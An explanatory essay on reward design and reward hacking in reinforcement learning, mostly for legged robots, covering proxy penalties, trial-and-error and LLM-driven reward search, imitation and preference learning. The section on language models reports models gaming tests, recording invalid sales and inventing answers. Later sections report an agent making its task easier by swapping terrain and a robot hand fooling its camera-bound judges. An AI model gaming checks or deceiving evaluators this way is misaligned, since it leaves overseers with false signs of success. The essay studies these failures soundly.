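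For a walking robot, this suggests that a reward that worked with a small network or a short training run needs testing again with a larger network or a longer run. Watching the robot is a better test than reading its total reward, since the total rises whether the robot is learning to walk as intended or to exploit the reward.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

More recently, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by an average of 301 per cent in programming tasks and 43 per cent in other tasks. These are relative increases, so a rise of 301 per cent would take a rate of 5 per cent to about 20 per cent.

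In the programming tasks, one automatic test expected a wrong answer, so a model that submitted code passing every test had gamed the task. In a sales task, a model could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The researchers suggest that programming showed the largest rise because the models had trained on many programming problems. The pair with the smallest rise, 32 per cent, started from a model that had already learned from the written reasoning of two other reasoning models.

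More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed their tasks more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because before the extra training some models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether that training rewarded similar tricks or encouraged a style of reasoning that leads to them. Unlike the learners in the traffic study, these models exploited faults in tasks they had not trained on.

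When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers in the data-entry task fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. Giving models a similar option worked less well in programming.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models earned a high visible reward but did poorly on a hidden safety objective in simple grid worlds designed for safety research. The models had not been trained on these tasks, and training them with reinforcement learning did not correct the problem.

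### Staying close to a policy that works

If more optimisation makes a faulty proxy more dangerous, one remedy is to limit how far the learner can move from behaviour that people already trust. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this idea into their definition of reward hacking. They argue that designers choose a proxy by imagining typical behaviour and picking a number that correlates with the true objective under it. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes.

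One definition of reward hacking starts from a *base policy*, such as normal human driving. A reasonable proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This excludes proxies that were unreasonable from the start, as well as small misrankings among policies that all earn more true reward than the base policy.

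The correlation gives no information about situations that the base policy never reaches. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving can't reveal that average speed is a bad measure there. To keep the learner away from such situations, Laidlaw and colleagues train it to maximise

J_proxy − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here J_proxy is the average proxy reward, with later steps discounted, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. The penalty for moving away from the base policy is larger when the correlation is weaker.

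Suppose a robot already walks well and spends 1 per cent of its time leaning far forward. A new policy spends 10 per cent of its time that way and is otherwise the same. Then

χ² = 0.1² / 0.01 + 0.9² / 0.99 − 1 = 0.82

If r is 0.8, the penalty is 0.6 × √0.82, or about 0.54 standard deviations of the proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward improves by more than the penalty, the true reward must have improved too. If the old policy had leaned forward only 0.01 per cent of the time, the penalty would be about 6 standard deviations. If it had never leaned forward, the guarantee would not apply.

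Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, which compares the two policies' choices of action in each state. This penalty can miss gradual drift. In the diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A walking robot could likewise fall by leaning slightly further on every step.

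Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks, among others. Without any penalty, the learner's true reward in traffic was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. With the penalty, the learner beat the base policy in all three tasks. In traffic and diabetes, it closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the epidemic task it closed only 11 per cent. These figures are for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not see in practice.

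In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) more cautiously consider every possible true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in every environment they tested. But the worst possible reward has no lower limit in states that the base policy never visits, so this method also depends on which states that policy visits.

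### Robots that can't yet walk

An untrained robot has no behaviour worth staying close to. In the earlier toy calculation, it stayed upright for a second about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Suppose a trained robot spends half its time in states that the untrained one visits that rarely. Then χ² is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, and with r at 0.8 the penalty is over 9 million standard deviations. No realistic walking reward could rise by that much, so the learner would do better to keep falling. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can't show any progress in the extreme case, where every improvement requires something the base policy never does.

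The definition is also too weak when the base policy is a robot that falls over, because a policy then counts as reward hacking only if it does worse than falling. A walker that hooks its legs together and slides forward does better than falling, so it would not count. And a proxy that correlates with good walking among a thousand different falls may be useless for comparing two steady gaits.

The method is better suited to a robot that already walks. An engineer could take a reliable gait as the base policy and train the robot to use less energy, with a penalty for entering unfamiliar states. The gains would be limited because a robot that has only trotted has never visited most of the states involved in bounding, and the penalty would discourage it from entering them. An engineer who wanted a new gait would have to relax the penalty and accept more risk.

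When a robot has no competent policy to start from, engineers use cruder restrictions, such as Fu and colleagues' limits on joint commands, height and tilt. These limits would have stopped a robot from travelling on its back or its hips, whatever the reward. But they allow a continuous range of policies, so by the reasoning of Skalse and colleagues, the reward remains hackable within that range. The robot can still drag a foot or stamp, and the engineer has to notice this and change the reward.

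## Searching for a reward by trial and error

Engineers usually discover what is wrong with a reward by training a robot on it. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, divides the usual process into four steps:

- Write a candidate problem, including its reward.
- Pick a learning algorithm.
- Train a policy.
- If the policy isn't right, change the problem, especially the reward, and train again.

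*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written, and 22 had refined theirs by trial and error. Eighteen judged the result by watching the trained agent, while only six plotted the return.

This loop is an optimisation. Training searches for the policy with the highest return under a given reward, while the designer searches for the reward whose trained policy looks best. If A(R) is the policy that algorithm A learns from reward R, and F is the designer's judgement of a policy, the designer is looking for the R that maximises F(A(R)). Designers usually judge a policy by watching it, so they can catch a dragged foot that no term in the reward measures. But the result also depends on A, so the designer may settle on a reward that works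 only with a particular algorithm, group of settings and length of training.

### Rewards that suit one learner

Booth and colleagues tested for this kind of overfitting in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The true objective is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers allowed nine values for each number and removed the reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196.

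They trained ten Q-learning agents on every reward, then repeated the experiment with a different discount or a different learning rate, which controls how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. The rankings of the rewards hardly agreed, which suggests that how well a reward worked depended on these settings. Between discounts of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation was 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, so two rewards picked at random kept the same order only about 54 per cent of the time.

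One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained on it spent an average of about 12,600 steps not hungry with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,300 with 0.8. The ranking of reward functions also changed with the learning algorithm. For 107 reward functions written by experts, the rank correlations between pairs of four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

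With ten runs per reward, every score still depends partly on chance. This noise pushes a rank correlation towards zero, so the true disagreement may be smaller than it appears from these figures. The individual reversals are more certain, because the researchers repeated the most extreme Q-learning cases 1,000 times.

Walking rewards may be less fragile, since Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward with three algorithms. But the finding complicates comparisons like the one by Sabatini and colleagues, who trained a new algorithm with rewards that engineers had tuned for the usual one. If the new algorithm does worse on some robot, the cause could be the reward rather than the algorithm.

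### What thirty experts submitted

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to solve the same task. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus.

Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53 per cent) were misspecified, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under the reward did worse than the intended one. Twenty-five of the rewards were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners. A designer who watched an agent only in an easy layout could therefore have missed the mistake.

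Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This order looks sensible, but a learner adds the rewards up. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent reaches it before becoming thirsty and eats for ten steps:

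- walking to the food: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- eating: 10 × 1 = 10
- walking back thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9

The round trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step, so the best policy is never to eat.

The experts also overfitted their rewards. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward with which a standard algorithm scored 138,092 and submitted one with which it scored 1,031. The test left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so although it shows that their final rewards carried over badly to other learners, it doesn't show that they chose badly for their own.

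Ninety-seven per cent of the participants added some shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse true objective. Booth and colleagues conclude that designers should define the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers could then tune the second version for each algorithm and use the first to compare the results. The first version already existed in Hungry Thirsty, but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying it is difficult in many tasks.

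### Checking a reward without training

Some mistakes are visible before any training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks. Four can reveal a definite fault:

- unsafe shaping
- a pair of outcomes in the wrong order
- too much tolerance of risk
- a loophole that trained agents exploit

The other four are warning signs: a missing quantity, a quantity that counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

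They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. To check the order of outcomes, they compared two drives that any sensible person would rank the same way. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and the other stays parked. In Knox's slides, a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash:

- driving, then crashing: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3
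- staying parked: 0

Nine of the published rewards allowed this comparison, and seven gave the crash the higher return.

The other two passed but set the acceptable crash risk too high. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash −50 and a parked car 0. Five completed trips then offset one crash, so training would favour driving over staying parked even if almost one trip in six ended in a crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

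A large crash penalty might teach a car that still drives badly to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves.

The same check works for walking. With the weights for small four-legged robots, a gentle gait earned about 1.77 per step and standing still about 0.78. In a 20-second episode at fifty steps a second, a robot that walks for ten seconds and then falls collects 500 × 1.77 = 885, which is more than the 1,000 × 0.78 = 780 it would collect by standing still throughout. In simulation the fall is harmless and may even help a beginner. An owner with one expensive robot might prefer it to stand still, and a fall penalty of more than 105 would give standing still the higher return.

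All eight driving teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues accept it in two cases: when tuning a separate shaping reward, and when the designer comes to understand the task differently after watching a policy. The second case is common in walking, where engineers often don't know they object to a gait until they see it.

### Language models in the loop

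Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, handed most of the loop to a language model. Their system works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions as code.
3. The system trains a policy on each one and scores it with a *fitness function*, a fixed measure of success.
4. For the best reward, the system lists how the fitness and each separate term changed during training.
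5. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 revised rewards, which go back to step 3.

The model's instructions for revising a reward resemble an engineer's rules of thumb. The model should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and bring any term that is much larger than the others into a suitable range. With 16 policies trained per round, five rounds in each of five independent runs produce 400 trained policies per task.

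Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with ones that researchers had written for 29 simulated tasks, including walking robots and robot hands. Eureka's rewards led to higher fitness on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. When GPT-4 was given only the fitness, without the list of separate terms, the average score on the nine tasks outside the two-handed set fell by 28.6 per cent.

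The comparison gave each side an advantage. Eureka searched for rewards that scored well on the same measure used to judge the comparison, but the benchmark's developers had tuned the training settings for the human rewards.

A high score in simulation also doesn't guarantee a usable gait. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a robot can often raise its simulated score by overworking its motors, so the search tends to discard rewards with safety terms. When they trained a policy with plain Eureka and ran it on a physical Go1, the robot didn't move forward. They then told the language model to include terms for stability and smoothness, and the resulting policy moved at 1.21 metres per second. When a language model also chose how widely to vary the simulated physics, 16 configurations averaged 1.66 metres per second and the best reached 1.83.

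A human-designed set-up reached 1.32, but its policy had to learn a range of speeds, while the others trained only for 2 metres per second. The researchers also picked the best of the 16 by testing them all on the real robot, so the average is the fairer figure.

### Later systems on legged robots

Many variants followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) implements 14 methods and reruns six published ones on matched budgets. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the REvolve method performed best on every group of tasks except the simulated humanoids. Most other differences between methods were within the margin of error.

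CurricuLLM, from 2025, has a language model split a task into an ordered list of easier ones and write a reward for each. According to Li and colleagues, a simulated humanoid trained this way missed its commanded speed by 0.46 metres per second, compared with 0.41 for a human-designed reward and 1.13 for a single, unrefined generated reward.

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to propose rules, rather than reward weights, in a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. The pipeline then uses recordings of expert motion to set the numbers in each rule and discard rules that the experts themselves break. The reward measures how well the robot satisfies the remaining rules. The researchers have tested the pipeline only in simulation so far.

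Two other papers on legged robots are more critical. *MAPL* (2026) says generated rewards still need repeated revision and substantial manual tuning in complex tasks. *MimicAgent* (2026) calls generated rewards brittle, especially for less common machines such as four-legged robots with wheels. Both papers propose alternatives, which creates an incentive to stress these faults.

### An agent that ran the experiments

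In a March 2026 case study, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta gave Claude access to a code repository and four graphics cards, and it carried out most of an engineer's trial-and-error loop. Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot that had to follow commanded speeds over rough ground. It ran them in 14 waves and planned each wave from the results of the last.

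The agent did not write a reward from scratch. It copied four terms from openly available code, covering diagonal gaits, even air time between the feet, symmetrical joints, and foot contact when the robot has no command. It then tuned their weights along with those of the existing terms. Its first settings were too harsh, and the robots collapsed immediately. Milder penalties worked, and the agent then mostly changed one weight at a time:

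| Reward | Total reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate penalties, stronger gait and tracking terms | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| Higher tracking weights (7 and 3.5) | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| Half the gait weight, higher penalties on height and tilt | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| Higher penalty on uneven air time | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| Still higher tracking weights (8 and 4) | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The last row has the highest total reward, but its velocity error is worse than that of the three rows above it. Raising a weight raises the total even if the robot moves as before, so the agent had to compare the runs by velocity error. In the best run, 97 per cent of episodes lasted until the time limit.

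A person set the broad goals, such as tuning two learning methods and consulting published code for the terrain. The agent chose the details, stopped frozen runs and fixed software errors. When it found that the simulator kept freezing on terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes, it replaced that terrain with smoother slopes and bumps. This made the later experiments possible but also made the task easier, so anyone who needed a robot for stairs would have had to object to the change.

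With the same reward and terrain as a successful run of the other learning method, the robot trained with HIM barely moved. It rarely fell, so most of its episodes also lasted until the time limit, but its velocity error stayed above 1.4. An agent that judged policies by survival alone could have mistaken this for success. Khandelwal and Gupta treat the result as evidence only about their own version of HIM, which is wise because how well a reward works can depend heavily on the learning method.

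The study didn't use a physical robot or compare its results with a human engineer's. Repeats of the best configuration gave exactly the same error, 0.263, so they may have shared a random seed. If they did, they don't show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

### What is left for the designer

Automation reduces the human effort in the search, since a program can train hundreds of policies without anyone watching them. But the program still needs a fitness measure to decide which rewards to keep. Eureka took its measures from the benchmarks, and Khandelwal and Gupta's agent relied mainly on velocity error. The specification problem therefore moves from the reward to the fitness measure. A wider search is also more likely to find a policy that scores well because of a flaw in that measure.

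One argument for automation is that success is often easier to state than a dense reward. A training reward has to rank behaviours correctly and guide an untrained policy, whereas a fitness measure only has to rank finished policies, so it can be sparse. Eureka measured cabinet opening by whether the door had moved past a set point. For the ANYmal robot, it summed the errors in speed and turning rate, while Rudin and colleagues' reward for the same robot had nine terms. Li and colleagues tested 30 design choices and report that only four clearly helped, including the use of task success as the fitness measure.

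This reply is convincing for cabinets but less so for walking, where no single event shows that the robot has succeeded. In the comparison of reward-writing methods, human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for robot arms but only 0.26 for humanoids. Of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine scored more than 75 per cent of a reference reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

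*PhySA* describes a humanoid trained with Eureka that swung its legs on the spot and ended its episodes within 3 millimetres of where it started. It earned 4.73 per step, close to the bonus of 5 for staying up. The paper's own robot, which moved forward, earned 4.37 at the same stage of training because walking took more effort. A search that selected rewards by this return would have kept the one that produced no walking.

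Another option is to let a model watch the trained robot and add its visual analysis to the feedback, as the system in *RDA* (2026) does. Li and colleagues report that its humanoids scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for a version of Eureka that received only numerical feedback. But GPT-4.1 gave those scores, and such judges make mistakes. In a test on robot arms, the best of 13 automatic failure detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

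People can also supply the measure through examples. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an agent designed a camera-based reward for fastening a zip tie. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, labelled them, and set the required accuracy. The agent could study its errors on a held-out set but could not train on that set or change how the score was calculated. This works well when people can easily agree on whether the tie is fastened.

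For running, Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness measure with a person, who watched a simulated humanoid after each round and described what to correct. GPT-4 then revised the reward. The researchers showed 20 other people videos of the resulting gait beside the best one from the automatic search. The gait developed with human feedback looked safer and more stable, and a large majority preferred it. It was also slightly slower, so the automatic search, which scored gaits only by distance covered, would have rejected it.

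## Replacing written terms with example motions or human judgement

The people who compared the two running gaits could say which they preferred, but few of them could have written a formula for that preference. Good movement may be easier to show or recognise than to describe. Some researchers therefore supply recordings of good movement and reward the robot for resembling them. Others ask people to judge the robot's own attempts and compute a reward from the judgements.

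### Paying for closeness to a recording

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy short recordings of human movement. Such a recording, called a *reference motion*, gives the pose of the body at each moment. It doesn't give the forces that produced the pose, so the policy has to find those by trial and error. The imitation reward compares the character with the recording at the same moment:

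r = 0.65 exp(−2A) + 0.1 exp(−0.1V) + 0.15 exp(−40H) + 0.1 exp(−10C)

Each capital letter is a sum of squared differences between the character and the recording. A covers joint angles in radians, V joint speeds, H the positions of hands and feet in metres, and C the position of the centre of mass. Suppose the character matches the recording except that it bends one knee 0.5 radians too far, which puts the foot 20 centimetres out of place. The first exponential falls to 0.61 and the third to 0.20, so the reward is about 0.62 out of 1.

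This is still a composite reward with hand-chosen weights. But a humanoid learned 24 skills, from walking to cartwheels, with the same formula and weights, and only the recording changed. An engineer writing each reward from scratch would have had to describe the motion for every skill, including the cartwheel.

The recording also helps with exploration, because it contains states that an untrained character would never reach. Peng and colleagues started each episode at a random moment of the recording, so a character learning a backflip often began in mid-air. It could then discover that completing the rotation earned a high reward before it had learned to jump. Without the random starts, it made a small backward hop and stayed upright. It still earned 73 per cent of the maximum return, compared with 79 per cent for the full method, so the return was a poor guide to whether it had learned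 the flip. The researchers also ended an episode when the head or torso touched the ground. Without that rule, a character could fall and imitate the movement while lying down.

Copying a movement doesn't ensure that the movement achieves its purpose. A character rewarded only for imitating a baseball pitch hit a randomly placed target in 5 per cent of trials. When it was also rewarded for hitting the target, with weights of 0.7 for imitation and 0.3 for the target, it succeeded in 75 per cent. With the target reward alone it succeeded in 93 per cent, by running towards the target with the ball in its hand.

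### Paying for movement that a classifier mistakes for a recording

A tracking reward ties the robot to the timing of one recording, which is awkward for a robot that has to change speed or turn on command. *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, drops the moment-by-moment comparison. It trains a classifier, D, which receives two successive states and estimates whether they came from the recordings or from the robot. Training minimises

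average of (D − 1)² over recorded motion + average of (D + 1)² over the robot's motion

This pulls the classifier's output towards 1 for recordings and −1 for the robot. A further penalty keeps the output from changing sharply around recorded examples, which would make training unstable. The robot then earns a style reward of

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

A movement with a score of 1 earns the full reward of 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing. The designer adds a weighted task reward, such as one for moving in a given direction.

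The classifier and the policy train together. If the robot finds an odd movement that scores well, that movement joins the classifier's examples of robot motion, and its score should fall. With a written term, the robot can keep exploiting a loophole until an engineer notices it.

However, the classifier can only detect differences in the quantities it receives. Without joint velocities, a character that should have rolled could end up holding a fixed pose on the ground. Even with velocities, a character trained on a front flip often shuffled forwards to avoid falling. Given many varied recordings, a policy tends to copy a few and ignore the rest. Tracking also reproduced single recordings more accurately in 18 of 20 tests. For a walk, its average error was 1.8 centimetres, compared with 3.0 for the classifier.

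### A dog's gait against thirteen written terms

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, tested the classifier on a four-legged A1. They took 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German shepherd and fitted them to the robot's body. For comparison, they trained a policy with 13 written style terms based on the reward by Rudin and colleagues, and another with no style reward at all. Every policy also had two written task terms, for speed and turning rate. In simulation they measured the speed reached and the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed:

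| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with classifier | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Speed with 13 terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed with no style reward | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost with classifier | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost with 13 terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost with no style reward | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

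The policy with no style reward matched the commands best, but it moved by vibrating its legs, and the researchers judged it too violent for the real machine. The other two policies both missed the commanded speed by 0.06 metres per second on average, but the classifier's policy used 21 to 32 per cent less energy. On the physical robot, it paced at 1 metre per second and changed to a canter at 2, although nobody had specified when to change gait.

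Escontrela and colleagues credit the energy saving to evolution, which has made dogs efficient walkers. The written reward may also have been a weak baseline. Its torque penalty used the coefficient for the much heavier ANYmal, which is a twentieth of the one in later rewards for small four-legged robots. Fu and colleagues had already obtained efficient gaits on the same model of robot from a short written reward with an energy term. The comparison shows that a few seconds of motion can replace a long list of style terms, but a better-tuned list might have narrowed the energy gap.

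### Clean references and short rewards

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended motion tracking on humanoid hardware to jumping spins, sprints and cartwheels. It also combined learned motions in one policy that can perform new tasks, such as walking to waypoints or avoiding obstacles, without retraining. A simple cost function for each task steers the policy while it runs. The engineer still writes down the goal, but no longer has to describe how the robot should move.

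Recordings of human motion don't fit a robot with different proportions. A crude conversion can leave the feet sliding along the floor or push the hands through a box. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *OmniRetarget* that engineers have added reward terms for foot contact, slipping and air time partly to make up for these faults. Their program corrects the motion before training. For each frame, it searches for the robot pose that best preserves the spatial relations between the body, the object and the ground. No body part may pass through anything, joints must stay within their limits on angle and speed, and a foot on the ground must not slide.

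With references of this quality, they needed only five kinds of reward term:

- matching the reference motion of the body
- matching the reference motion of any object the robot carries
- a penalty for abrupt actions
- a penalty for exceeding joint limits
- a penalty for collisions between parts of the robot's own body

The researchers took the reward weights from *BeyondMimic* without tuning them. In a 30-second sequence, a physical Unitree G1 carried a 4.6-kilogram chair to a platform, used it as a step, climbed up, leapt off and rolled on landing. It also climbed a platform 0.9 metres high, about 70 per cent of its own height, and completed a backflip off a wall in five out of five attempts. The wall flip required changes to the standard setup because the robot's rigid foot has to meet the wall at a different angle from a human foot. The researchers removed the reward for matching foot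 orientation and allowed larger errors before an episode ended.

Yang and colleagues trained policies with identical settings on reference motions from four conversion methods, to isolate the effect of the references. In simulated object-carrying, policies trained on motions from their own method succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 71, 51 and 4 per cent for the other three. The rules against sliding feet and impossible joint angles had moved from the reward into the program that prepares the reference motions, where they are strict limits and need no weights.

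The policies also had no direct information about the objects or terrain around them, and each climbing motion needed its own policy. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, observe that tracking typically doesn't generalise beyond the training motions, while classifier methods often reproduce a particular motion too loosely for a robot that has to mimic a person in real time. The researchers still had to filter out by hand the human motions that their humanoid couldn't perform.

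Researchers now have far more motion data to use. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a 1,000-hour data set, and *RedirectMimic* (2026) cites new trackers that aim for physically consistent references or add perception. But a motion that has been recorded, or drawn by a designer, can still be impossible for the robot's body.

### A reference that no robot could follow

Bora designed a leg lift by hand for the simulated humanoid that had earlier twisted its waist to the limit. The motion stayed within every joint limit, but with one leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot. A robot can hold still on one foot only if its centre of mass is above that foot, so the robot would have fallen over if it had copied the pose.

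Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the exploration. Each one changed the quantity it was aimed at, but the robot never stood on one leg. Falling carried a large penalty, so keeping both feet down was a sensible response to the reward. In one leg-lift run, the hip that should have raised the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, but the average error over all joints and moments was about 4 degrees, so the policy looked successful in the training log. An automatic check on that average kept passing the policy and making the task harder.

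The repair was a matter of geometry. Leaning the supporting leg sideways moves the centre of mass by about 0.95 centimetres per degree, so a lean of 20 degrees reduced the offset from 21 centimetres to 2. When Bora sent the repaired motion directly to the joints, the foot stayed clear of the ground throughout. However, a policy that had to discover the lean from the reward still leaned by only 1 to 3 degrees. Bora therefore built the reference into the joint commands:

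target angle = default angle + reference offset + 0.5 × policy output

A policy that outputs zero now performs the repaired motion, so the policy only has to learn corrections to it. The example covers one simulated robot, but the argument about balance applies to any slow movement on one foot. Changing the reward weights cannot make a robot hold a physically impossible pose, and even a possible pose may be hard to find from the reward.

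### Movements that nobody has recorded

When a robot has no suitable model to copy, researchers can create the example motions themselves. Peng and colleagues taught a simulated dragon to walk from an artist's animation. In *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a six-legged robot to use the tripod gait of insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing. They used an optimisation program to generate 8.6 seconds of this gait on flat ground, and a classifier trained on that motion supplied the style reward. The physical robot then crossed rough terrain without cameras.

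Example motions replaced the reward terms that would have described the gait, but written terms still protected the motors. The reward kept nine written penalties, for example on torque, collisions and abrupt actions. In simulation, policies trained without these penalties did better early on, but on some terrain the robot eventually travelled further when trained with the full reward.

This works when the designer already knows which gait to compute. For other behaviour, a person may recognise success without being able to demonstrate or calculate it.

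### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a method for such cases:

1. The policy acts, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to assign rewards that explain the choices.
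4. The policy trains on the predicted rewards and produces new clips.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This logistic choice formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. To allow for careless answers, the researchers assumed that a person picks at random 10 per cent of the time.

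"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses the difference in estimated reward between two clips to predict which one a person will prefer. The paper compares this formula to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Walking has no equivalent of checkmate, but a person can still judge which of two clips is better.

The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and from these the method taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips and land upright. On eight standard simulated tasks, judged mostly by hired contractors, training with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as training on the true reward. On one of these tasks, human judgements worked better than those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The contractors were told to prefer a robot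 that was standing upright, and this guided learning better than the benchmark's own bonus for posture.

People had to keep comparing clips as the policy changed. When the reward model learned only from clips made early in training, its predictions were poor in the new situations the policy later reached. In the video game *Pong*, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but did not learn to score, so the rallies went on endlessly.

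### What the judges can't see

The standard simulated tasks penalise large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because a person can't see torque in a video. A physical robot trained only on people's comparisons of videos could therefore learn a gait that looks graceful but overheats its motors.

Judges can also misread what they do see. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment from the same project in which a simulated hand had to grasp an object while people judged it from a single camera angle. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to hold something it wasn't touching. This could have happened even if the reward model had predicted every human choice correctly, and more comparisons from the same angle would have strengthened the error. The researchers fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to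 judge.

The choice formula can go wrong even when the judges see everything. Van Roy discusses an experiment with the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People prefer clips that show progress towards the key. The formula explains each preference by rewards earned within the clip, so the reward model learned to give high rewards for being near the top of the ladder, and the policy stopped there. This is the error of treating means as ends, and the theorem about it applies to learned rewards as well as written ones. In 2024, Van Roy and Marklund proposed correcting this by adding the estimated value of a clip's last state to its total reward. The formula can then account for preferences based on what the person expected to happen next.

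### What each method requires

| Method | What the designer supplies | What a learner can exploit | What a new task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written terms | Formulas and weights | Anything the terms omit or misprice | New terms or weights |
| Tracking a recording | A motion the robot can perform and a measure of closeness | Averages that hide one large error | A new motion, and often a task term |
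| Classifier | Seconds of motion, a list of inputs and a task term | Differences missing from the inputs | A new task term, if the old motions suit it |
| Comparisons | Instructions and hundreds of judgements | Whatever the judges overlook | New judgements |

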